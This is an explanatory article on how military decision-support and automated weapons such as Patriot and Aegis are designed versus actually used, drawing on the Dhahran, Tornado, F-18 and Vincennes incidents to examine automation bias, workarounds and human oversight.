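# Human-machine teaming in military decision-making: how tools are designed to be used and how they are used

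## What is the gap between a military tool's designed function and its use?

Armed forces use software and automated equipment to identify aircraft, find targets, plan operations and recommend actions. Their designers must make assumptions about who will use these tools, for what task and with how much checking, but crews and staffs in the field often use them differently.

One example of this gap involves a GPS receiver in Afghanistan. On 5 December 2001, a US Air Force controller on the ground north of Kandahar was using the receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position for a B-52 bomber when the battery died and he replaced it. *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002), citing a senior defence official, reported that the battery change led to the accident. When the receiver restarted, it held the controller's own position instead of the target's, and he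 did not realise it. The bomb killed three US soldiers. Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002) reported that five Afghans also died and that Hamid Karzai, soon to be Afghanistan's interim leader, was among the injured. Soldiers call such an attack on one's own or allied forces fratricide.

The receiver had not malfunctioned. By default, it returned to its own position after a restart, which is sensible for navigation but deadly when someone is using the receiver to supply the aim point for a 2,000-pound bomb.

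### The basic terms

A decision-support system is software that processes information and offers an assessment or recommendation, which a person can accept or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. Machine learning has since shifted the work from writing rules by hand to training on data. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, sorts the systems by whether they describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action, though one product may do all three.

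The products vary enormously in the range of tasks they handle. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) mention a tool that works out from an image which areas a sniper at a given point could see. The purpose of that tool is fairly easy to state. They also describe demonstrations of chatbots that identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to a drone.

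In human-machine teaming, people and automated systems each do part of a shared task. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word "team" will mislead users about what the software can do, and prefers terms such as "supertools". The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* considers his objection but keeps the word, partly because armed forces have long worked with animals and partly because it sets a standard for designers to aim at. But the report also holds that a soldier's gun, helmet or map is not a teammate and that current AI systems fall well short of being good ones, so by its test much of the software in military headquarters is equipment.

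Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, finds that US and British documents put the human in charge and divide the work according to what people and machines each do best. Bode doubts that the work can be divided so neatly, because handing a task to a machine gives the person a new one, usually monitoring the machine, which people do badly.

A tool's designed function is the task, users, conditions and human checks for which its developers built and tested it. Its use in practice is what operators and staffs do with it. The definition of designed function includes human checks because a tool's error rate means little without them. If the developers counted on an analyst to review every output, a unit that drops the review is running a different system, even if the code is unchanged. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises commanders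 to ask what the human and the machine can do "as a single system within a given context".

### Where the designed function is written down

A military tool's designed function is spread across several documents. Requirements documents set out what the buyer asked for. Test reports, including those from any operational test (a trial by typical users under realistic conditions), record the conditions in which the tool worked. Manuals explain how to operate the tool, doctrine sets out when units should use it, and a commercial supplier's terms may forbid some uses. Different offices write these documents at different times, and the documents can contradict each other.

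A tool's designed function can be hard to establish, as it was for the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who spent some 35 years around the system, explains in *Patriot Wars* that its engineers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-missile system for nuclear war. They included the mode because it was available and might prove useful in some Cold War emergency. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use that mode, although some people in the Army had wanted it to be the preferred way of operating. An officer could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about the designers' intent from the console and from the Army's guidance.

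Documents can also leave things out. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) recalls that pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know their aircraft carried the software behind two fatal crashes. The manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no new training. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, does not cover software that only recommends targets. Definitions can also differ between allies. The United States attached a reservation to NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine because its own definition of "target" is narrower. Software that uses NATO's definition could therefore nominate things that an American staff would not count as targets.

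It is therefore hard to judge a crew against "the developer's intent", because the phrase often has to mean the intent recorded in a particular document, and sometimes no such document exists.

### Where tools enter the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the military process of finding, checking, approving and striking targets, then assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff teach it in six phases: the commander's objectives, target development and prioritisation, analysis of capabilities, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, mission planning and execution, and assessment. Blanchard and Bruun condense these to four and describe what software does in each. Software does little so far in setting objectives, though wargames may influence a commander's aims. It does more in developing targets, where it can nominate a person whose recorded behaviour correlates with that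 of known suspects, rank the candidates, or estimate the likely harm to civilians. During the mission it can track a target's location and suggest which weapon is available. Afterwards it helps assess the damage. In practice the phases overlap, and staffs go back and forth between them.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in which analysts ask a system for targets. It combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list with confidence levels. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only the aircraft already overhead, and the system suggests a munition with a larger blast radius and gives a revised estimate of civilian harm. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risks. People make every choice, but the software determines which targets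 they see, in what order, and with what figures. It may therefore have considerable influence over who is hit, even though it cannot fire a weapon.

When a machine can fire, it matters a lot what happens if the operator does nothing. Patriot has both of the usual arrangements: a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if a person authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. If the operator is too distracted, confused or overloaded to act, the system therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode. Writers on autonomous weapons often call the first arrangement having a human "in the loop" and the second having a human "on the loop".

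In automatic mode, the operator's job is supervisory control: overseeing an automated process and stepping in when needed. Hawley thinks people are very poor at this because they must stay alert through long periods in which nothing happens and still know enough about the wider situation to overrule the machine within seconds. He believes an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. He acknowledges that he is drawing on his own experience, but his view agrees with decades of research on vigilance.

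Patriot's two modes also show that hardware alone does not determine a tool's designed function. A unit can use a switch to change the system from an autonomous weapon to a support for human decisions, or back. Blanchard and Bruun use Patriot to argue that the same equipment can be either, depending on its configuration, the rules of engagement and the chain of command.

### Five ways in which use departs from design

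Departures from design take several forms, which later get mixed up in accident reports and policy papers. It helps to separate them.

- Over-reliance: users trust a tool further than its accuracy warrants. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation went wrong, so that the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.
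- Rejection: users refuse or ignore a tool that would have helped. Lee and See's example is the operators who would not accept automated controllers in paper mills.
- Use outside tested conditions: the task stays the same but the surroundings change. Probasco and colleagues warn that a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may do badly over Germany or Russia.
- Workaround: users invent an unofficial procedure to get past a limitation of a tool or a rule. In 2003 Patriot commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready.
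- New purpose: users give the tool a job it was not built for. FalconView, a mapping program that Georgia Tech engineers designed for the F-16 fighter, spread to many other aircraft and to the other services.

The form of over-reliance that psychologists study most is automation bias, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice or misses something because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person rejects a machine's advice when following it would give better results. The term does not apply to an operator who ignores a machine's bad advice.

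Warranted trust in a tool can become over-reliance without any change in its users' behaviour. A crew may trust a tool exactly as much as its performance warrants, then move to a region where it performs worse and keep trusting it just as much. Performance can also decline without a move. Probasco and colleagues recall that models for predicting shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Users can only sometimes see that a model is getting worse.

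The same paper predicts that operators will use broad, chat-based tools for tasks that nobody has validated. That was a forecast in 2024, not an observation, but the reasoning is sound enough, because users can hardly stay within limits that the developer never set.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for this gap come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). There, "use" means the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. "Disuse" is neglect or under-use. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator with whatever tasks remain.

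Parasuraman and Riley attribute much of the disuse of automation to false alarms. Suppose that one radar track in a thousand is hostile, and that an alarm catches 99 per cent of hostile tracks but also sounds for 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 tracks, it will sound correctly 99 times and falsely 999 times. An operator who learns to ignore it will be right about ten times in eleven, but will miss real threats. According to Parasuraman and Riley, designers create this problem by setting the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the real event is.

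The military took up the scheme quickly. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, applied the terms "misuse" and "disuse" to automated aids. The two terms describe over-reliance and rejection well, but they fit the other forms less well. "Misuse" is also narrower in this technical sense than in ordinary speech. For example, a helicopter crew flying with an F-16 pilot's mapping program misuses it only if they trust the map too much.

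"Abuse" is the part of the scheme that accident inquiries most easily miss, because it happens in an office years before the accident. Parasuraman and Riley hold that it encourages both misuse and disuse. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes a similar point about AI weapons. It treats brittleness (failure in unusual situations) and opacity as design problems, "not operator problems", and holds that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a system reaches the field. The last claim is somewhat too strong, because an army can still change the doctrine, the crew and the training. But training cannot make up for a display that hides what the operator needs to know.

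### Why divergence is not always an error

One tradition in the study of work disputes the aim of making people use tools as designed. It distinguishes work as imagined, or how people assume a job should be done, from work as done, or what actually happens. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, traces the distinction to French ergonomics in the 1950s and argues that the two can never match exactly. Any plan for work also assumes certain conditions, which only a few industries, such as chip-making, can keep stable, and which militaries cannot keep stable in war.

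Hollnagel adds that people who plan their own day notice at once when it goes wrong and adjust, but they get no such feedback when they plan work for someone else to do in another place and at another time. Weapons designers, almost by definition, plan for other people in this way.

The gap can therefore show something about the job, and sometimes the user is right. Hollnagel and Dekker describe operating theatres with new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. The display as supplied did not let the team follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so before every operation technicians plugged in the cables, labelled and zeroed each channel, assigned the channels to a particular window and displayed that window. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to set it up again each time. Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that systems mostly work because people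 make up for design deficiencies, and that breaking the rules can be safer than following them in unusual situations.

Military users helped shape the design of FalconView. According to *Department Of Defense Usage of FalconView*, its developers received only very general requirements from the Air National Guard and worked out the details with the mission planners who used it every day. In the early years, users passed copies to one another because the program made their jobs easier, and the services officially adopted it later. Lindsay (2006), in *War Upon the Map*, treats it as an example of innovation by military users, which scholars had tended to overlook because they assumed that contractors produce the technology.

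No one knows how often users improve on a design and how often they make things worse. Hollnagel complains that organisations examine real work closely only after something has gone wrong, which makes departures from procedure look more dangerous than they are. The examples he gives with Dekker have the opposite bias, because most of them show people coping well. Not every workaround is sound. A Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F-18 in 2003 while the launcher-standby arrangement was in force.

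The good cases seem to differ from the bad in whether users know what the machine will do next. The surgical teams set up their screen before the operation, had time to check it, and could see whether it worked. The controller near Kandahar had no reason to recheck a number he had already entered.

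## How did Patriot crews come to rely on automation beyond its limits?

The US Army built Patriot for a war in Europe. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the system was meant to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. To avoid detection, a unit would move often and operate for only a few hours at each site.

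A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and eight launchers. A battalion usually has six batteries and coordinates them from its own control centre. The U.S. Army's 1987 field manual, which calls Patriot the first "fully automated, software-driven" American air-defence weapon, describes two separate settings. One determines whether engagement is semi-automatic or automatic, and the other determines whether the computer or a person identifies the objects on the radar. A crew can therefore decide whether to fire while relying on the computer to identify the target. That combination is probably relevant to one of the 2003 shootdowns.

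### From Safeguard to the Gulf

Patriot's engineers took its automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-missile system built for the narrow task of stopping a nuclear salvo at the edge of space. Once someone gave the go-ahead, its computer ran the defense with almost no human involvement. In such an attack, a wrong launch would have mattered far less than a missed warhead. Patriot covers lower and much more crowded airspace, where it is easier to misidentify an object.

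Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in 1984. Those studies suggested that its firing logic was too brittle to run automatically against aircraft. He also objected that the automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few points at which to influence the computer's reasoning. The Army's early guidance told crews not to use the mode, in line with these findings.

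This changed after the Army began upgrading Patriot in 1988 to hit short-range ballistic missiles. In 1991 Iraq fired Scuds at Saudi Arabia and Israel. A Scud flies at about five times the speed of sound. Hawley considers such an engagement too fast and too complex for a person to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, report that in both Gulf wars crews engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. They call this trading control, meaning that the computer takes over the task for that engagement instead of sharing it with the operator.

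This was a sensible choice for ballistic missiles and fairly close to what Safeguard's designers intended, but friendly aircraft were flying through the same airspace. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from 1991 of close calls in which the automatic mode misidentified friendly aircraft, though none ended in a shootdown.

### The Dhahran failure

Patriot's best-known failure in the Gulf War came on 25 February 1991, when a Scud hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounded 97 people. The battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire. It had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart.

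When Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be at the radar's next look and filters out everything outside a small zone around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears in the gate, the system treats it as a Scud and keeps tracking it.

The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second since start-up as a whole number, which the computer converted to seconds using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the converted time fell slightly further behind with each tick. Based on GAO's figures, the loss was roughly 0.000000095 seconds per tick, which is negligible over a minute but adds up to about 0.0034 seconds over the 36,000 ticks in an hour.

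| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The percentages for 8 and 20 hours come from GAO, and the others are scaled in proportion. The distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second, so an error of a third of a second displaces the gate by nearly 700 metres. The gate must have been about 275 metres across. After about 20 hours it had shifted by half its width, which put the Scud outside it, and the system could no longer track the missile. At Dhahran the gate was out of position by two and a half times its width.

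A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so crews could have prevented the problem by restarting every few hours, but nobody told them to. US commanders had decided against attaching data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, but Israeli commanders used them. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received Israeli data that showed the 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Army officials told GAO they had thought the Israeli experience was atypical because they assumed other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time.

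The officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February the office sent users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the gate. The officials did not specify how long, because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. They had not used the Israeli data to work out when that would happen, although the calculation is simple. The gate shifted by 20 per cent in eight hours, and at that rate it would shift by 50 per cent, enough to lose the target, in twenty. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

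The officials' assumption fit how the Patriot was designed to be used, since a battery that keeps moving will not run for days on end. But in the Gulf the Army placed Patriots in fixed positions to guard airfields, ports and cities against missiles that could arrive at any hour. The crew was therefore using the system outside the conditions in which it had been tested, and had no reason to suspect this.

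*Machine Failing*, a 2024 study of software in military accidents, blames the failure on the disconnect between the Army's users and the contractor's developers, and argues that better organisation within the Army could not have prevented it. The study seems right about the disconnect but goes too far in ruling out a remedy within the Army. The Army's project office had the data two weeks before the attack, and its message of 21 February could have included an instruction to restart the system twice a day.

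### How automatic became the default

The Army left the war very pleased with Patriot. The project manager credited it with success against 70 per cent of the Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind this assessment did not support it. The Army came to trust the system based on a record that it could not substantiate, although this does not prove that Patriot failed.

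Hawley thinks self-congratulation turned into complacency. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the known hazards of automation in air defence and urged the people who developed the system and its training to be careful with the automatic mode, but "got nowhere". Over the following years the Army put less experienced people in its Patriot crews and gave them less training.

Operational tests gave further warning of problems, as Patriot misclassified some of the objects it was tracking. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it, Hawley (2007) reports that the software upgrades did not fully fix these errors and that crews' training did not cover them. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's mistakes, but never tested whether they could. Hawley names "undisciplined automation", a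 term close in meaning to Parasuraman and Riley's "abuse", as the first cause of what followed.

Each upgrade gave the computer a little more to do, and operators gradually became supervisors without anyone having to decide that crews should stop thinking. The Army went on training them as operators. Army guidance from 2002, which CSET quotes, also reversed the original instruction and made automatic engagement the default, on the grounds that a ballistic missile leaves the user very little time to decide. The Navy, which had a very similar system in Aegis, continued to put more weight on human decisions. Hawley describes a Patriot culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

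### The British Tornado

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot's job in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. Crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as the pilot began his descent. A symbol on the battery's screen showed such a missile coming straight at the crew. They interrogated the aircraft's IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a transponder that should answer automatically, and got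 no reply. The crew fired, and their missile killed both airmen.

Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and the British board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Army had trained them to trust the system and recognise generic threats, but not to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

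It is not clear how long the crew could have waited. The British board says they had about a minute to decide, whereas Hawley gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different periods. The board's is probably more reliable, because it had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, while Hawley mentions his figure only in passing.

Sources also disagree about which engagement mode Patriot was in. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was operating "in autonomous mode", but in the British summary "autonomous" means that the battery was working without a proper link to its battalion, not that the computer fired on its own. The UK Ministry of Defence does not name the engagement mode, but states that the crew launched the missile. CSET writes that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the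 target. But the Defense Science Board calls Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic", and Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's adoption of the automatic mode.

These accounts are compatible if the Defense Science Board was describing how the force generally operated. Most likely, the computer classified the Tornado as a missile and a person then approved the shot. If so, the human check that semi-automatic mode is supposed to provide did not help, because the crew had little to check the computer's classification against except a transponder that was not working.

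### The launcher workaround and the F-18

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* reports that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before any launch, so they adopted the workaround of putting the launchers on standby. This presumably appealed to them because it added a human check while keeping the computer's speed for ballistic missiles.

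The workaround resembles semi-automatic mode, in which the operator authorises an attack on a particular target. But the system was still in automatic mode, and the operator controlled only whether the launchers were ready. The computer had already selected what to shoot at and would fire as soon as a launcher was ready.

On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. According to *Machine Failing*, pulses from several Patriot radars can produce such a "ghost track" when the radars operate close together and follow the same aircraft. The aircraft in this case was a US Navy F-18. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all took it for an Iraqi missile, according to Ricks (2004) in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*.

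The tactical director, in charge at the battalion's control centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley is sure the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush.

The weapon was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that destroys its target by colliding with it and turns on its own seeker for the final approach. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found the F-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

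An order to make launchers ready would normally be a step towards firing that still left time to reconsider. The workaround made it the order to fire for those few days, and an officer had to remember that while thinking about an incoming missile. Commanders had added the safeguard because they no longer fully trusted the computer's classifications, but it did not make the classifications more accurate. It only worked if the person lifting the standby first asked whether the target was real.

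After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission would often take too long when a ballistic missile was incoming, but Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles and Patriot did not fire again in the war.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged.

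With a ratio like that, most alarms will be false, for the reason Parasuraman and Riley gave. Suppose that Patriot correctly flags all nine missiles but also mistakes one flight in a thousand for a missile. It will then raise 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so about four alarms in five will be false. At an error rate of about one in 4,600, half the alarms will be false. For nine alarms in ten to be real, the system could misclassify only one of the 41,000 flights. These calculations understate the problem because they assume that each flight has only one chance of being misread. The board estimated that, with some 60 Patriot units in the field, the possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions.

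The number of false alarms is uncertain. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for a Texas television station, reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If that is right, they outnumbered the nine real missiles by at least twenty to one. Riggs also reported that both lost jets appeared as ballistic missiles, but the official inquiries agree that the system mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, so the report is not reliable in every detail.

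Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at all, according to a British press report in the AI Incident Database, an online archive of such cases. Every Patriot alarm for an anti-radiation missile, including the one that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew, was therefore false, however good the software was.

IFF should have caught many of these errors. But the encrypted version "performed very poorly", according to the Defense Science Board, as it had in many exercises before the war. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. A transponder's silence is strong evidence that an aircraft is hostile only if transponders are reliable, so Patriot crews needed to know whether they often failed.

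The board concluded that the automatic protocol and the training to trust the software would have suited a heavy missile attack. In such an attack, most alarms would be real and any delay could be fatal. The same protocol and training were dangerous in 2003, when many friendly aircraft were flying and enemy missiles arrived about once every three days.

Published failure rates for Patriot in this war vary because authors count different things.

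- Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units, made up of nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, which gives a fratricide rate of 18 per cent.
- *Machine Failing* gives three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent. It includes the F-16 encounter, in which the aircraft fired and the Patriot did not.
- *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) cites an Army report of 23 Iraqi missile launches, so the figure of nine covers only the missiles that Patriot engaged, not all those that Iraq fired.

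Hawley's 18 per cent is the better measure of how often a Patriot engagement was a mistake, and it is the figure a crew needs when deciding whether to fire. The two shootdowns come to about one in 20,000 sorties, which sounds much safer and might matter more to a pilot.

### Did the crews do as they were trained?

US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody was disciplined. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that Central Command concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

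The F-18 case was more contentious. Hawley recounts that an Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director. The board held that there was enough evidence after the launch for him to abort the missile in flight, as Patriot crews can. Hawley calls this "an obvious example of hindsight bias". In his view, the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do and what the command climate encouraged. The reprimand may never have been issued. Ricks quotes a Central Command spokeswoman as saying in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted".

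Hawley has a stake in this account, since he had warned the Army in 1992 and recounts with some satisfaction that a specialist on the investigating team later said his old paper had predicted everything. But people with no such stake reached similar conclusions. The British board criticised the crew's training and firing doctrine, and the Defense Science Board found the system's operating philosophy poorly suited to the conditions. Even the Army's own board, as Hawley quotes it, criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. That finding is hard to reconcile with a reprimand for one officer.

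Still, "they did as they were trained" describes the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado better than it does the tactical director. That crew followed its doctrine at each step, and the doctrine led it to fire at a friendly aircraft. The tactical director gave an order without realising what it would do, under an arrangement that was at most ten days old. Training had taught him to believe the missile track, but the accidental launch came from the workaround and from his losing track of the mode. The board's charge against him concerns only the time after the launch. Whether he could have seen the mistake and aborted in time depends on what his screen showed, and the board's reports are classified.

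The strongest evidence for Hawley's side came later, from different crews. The Army upgraded Patriot's software to deal with the faults of 2003 and ran an operational test with a unit. Hawley's team observed the preparations and the test, and found that training had again fallen short. It also found that fratricides like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent", which a lapse by one officer in April 2003 cannot explain.

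## What happens when crews reject, bypass or rework a tool?

Patriot crews trusted their machine too much in 2003. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes had accurate data from a similar machine but did not base their decision on it. They shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board.

The ship carried Aegis, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles against them. Its tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it. The crew told their captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards the ship.

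### Seven minutes in the Gulf

The fullest account is the Navy's own, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), in which Rear Admiral Fogarty of US Central Command compared the ship's tapes with the crew's testimony. Two of his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, added comments to his findings and disagreed with each other on some points.

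The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. One of the ship's guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment around the room where the crew worked at their consoles. Seven minutes passed between the radar first detecting the airliner and the missiles hitting it, and Rogers knew of a possible threat for less than four of them.

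The crew's first mistake was to trust a device too much. An operator queried the aircraft's transponder, which replies in different "modes"; all aircraft can use Mode III, but Mode II is military. The airliner replied in Mode III throughout, but the operator's handset briefly displayed a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The handset picked up replies only from a set distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand, and he left the distance set to Bandar Abbas for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty thinks the handset picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, because the weather that day carried signals unusually far. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen in front of the captain. The main Aegis system never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

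One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, two crew members thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims. The airliner did not answer the Vincennes's warnings, probably because the pilot was busy with the climb and wasn't listening to the emergency frequency.

### Did Aegis identify the aircraft as civilian?

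The Navy's inquiry supports the claim in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) that Aegis worked correctly, but not its claim that the system identified the aircraft as civilian. Operators could not tell an aircraft's size from the radar, and a crew member was the first to label this one "unknown, assumed enemy". Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", which was still left to human judgment.

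Aegis supplied three facts consistent with an airliner: a steady climb, a position inside a commercial air corridor and a Mode III code. None was conclusive. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed the corridors.

The crew therefore did not overrule a machine that had given them the right answer, so "algorithm aversion" is not quite the right term. Kahn and colleagues call the case a bias against automation, and some evidence supports this. The ship's senior anti-air officer testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. *Machine Failing* cites a Newsweek investigation in which a fellow officer said that the ship's tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen. But the crew had also believed a stray reading from a handset, so they seem to have neglected the better of two machines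 more than they distrusted machines in general.

### Why the crew reported a descent

The table compares the altitudes on the tapes with those that various crew members later remembered.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitudes remembered (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000; 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 10,000; 7,800 |
| 8 (impact) | 13,500 | 7,000 |

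These memories are poor evidence of what anyone saw before the captain fired. Fogarty found that the 7,800 feet one man reported was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after missile impact, when it was falling into the sea. But several people did hear reports before the launch that the aircraft was descending, and most of those reports came from the tactical information coordinator.

Fogarty suggests that the coordinator or his listeners confused distance with altitude. The coordinator gave correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away, then began to call out its distance whenever the ship's internal voice circuit was free. Crist records that the coordinator reported a fall of 1,000 feet per mile, and the coordinator remembered an altitude of 10,000 feet at ten miles. Mistaking miles for thousands of feet would produce exactly those figures.

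Another explanation is that the crew looked up the wrong aircraft. Aegis first tracked the airliner as number 4474 and then switched to 4131, the number the Sides was using. *Machine Failing* relays a reconstruction by a naval officer, Kristen Dotterway, in which the system made the change automatically and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

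The tapes partly support this. One operator called up track number 4474 for five seconds, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots before the impact, yet crew members remembered speeds of 445 or 450. Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of track numbers had occurred, but his finding covers only 4131, not the discarded 4474. However, 4474 disappeared from the system about forty seconds after the operator looked at it, at or before the moment the coordinator's reports went wrong. The coordinator also remembered noticing the change of number while the airliner was still more than 30 miles away.

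The best-known explanation is "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously reject or distort evidence that conflicts with what they expect. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist proposed it after Fogarty called them in because the tapes and the testimony differed so much. Some of the evidence supports it. The coordinator was certain he was watching an F-14, he was shouting by the end, and the figures on his own console contradicted him. But he had believed it was an F-14 for about three minutes while still reporting its altitude correctly, so the belief alone cannot explain why he went wrong when he did. *Machine Failing* cites later studies that point to too much information and clumsy displays instead.

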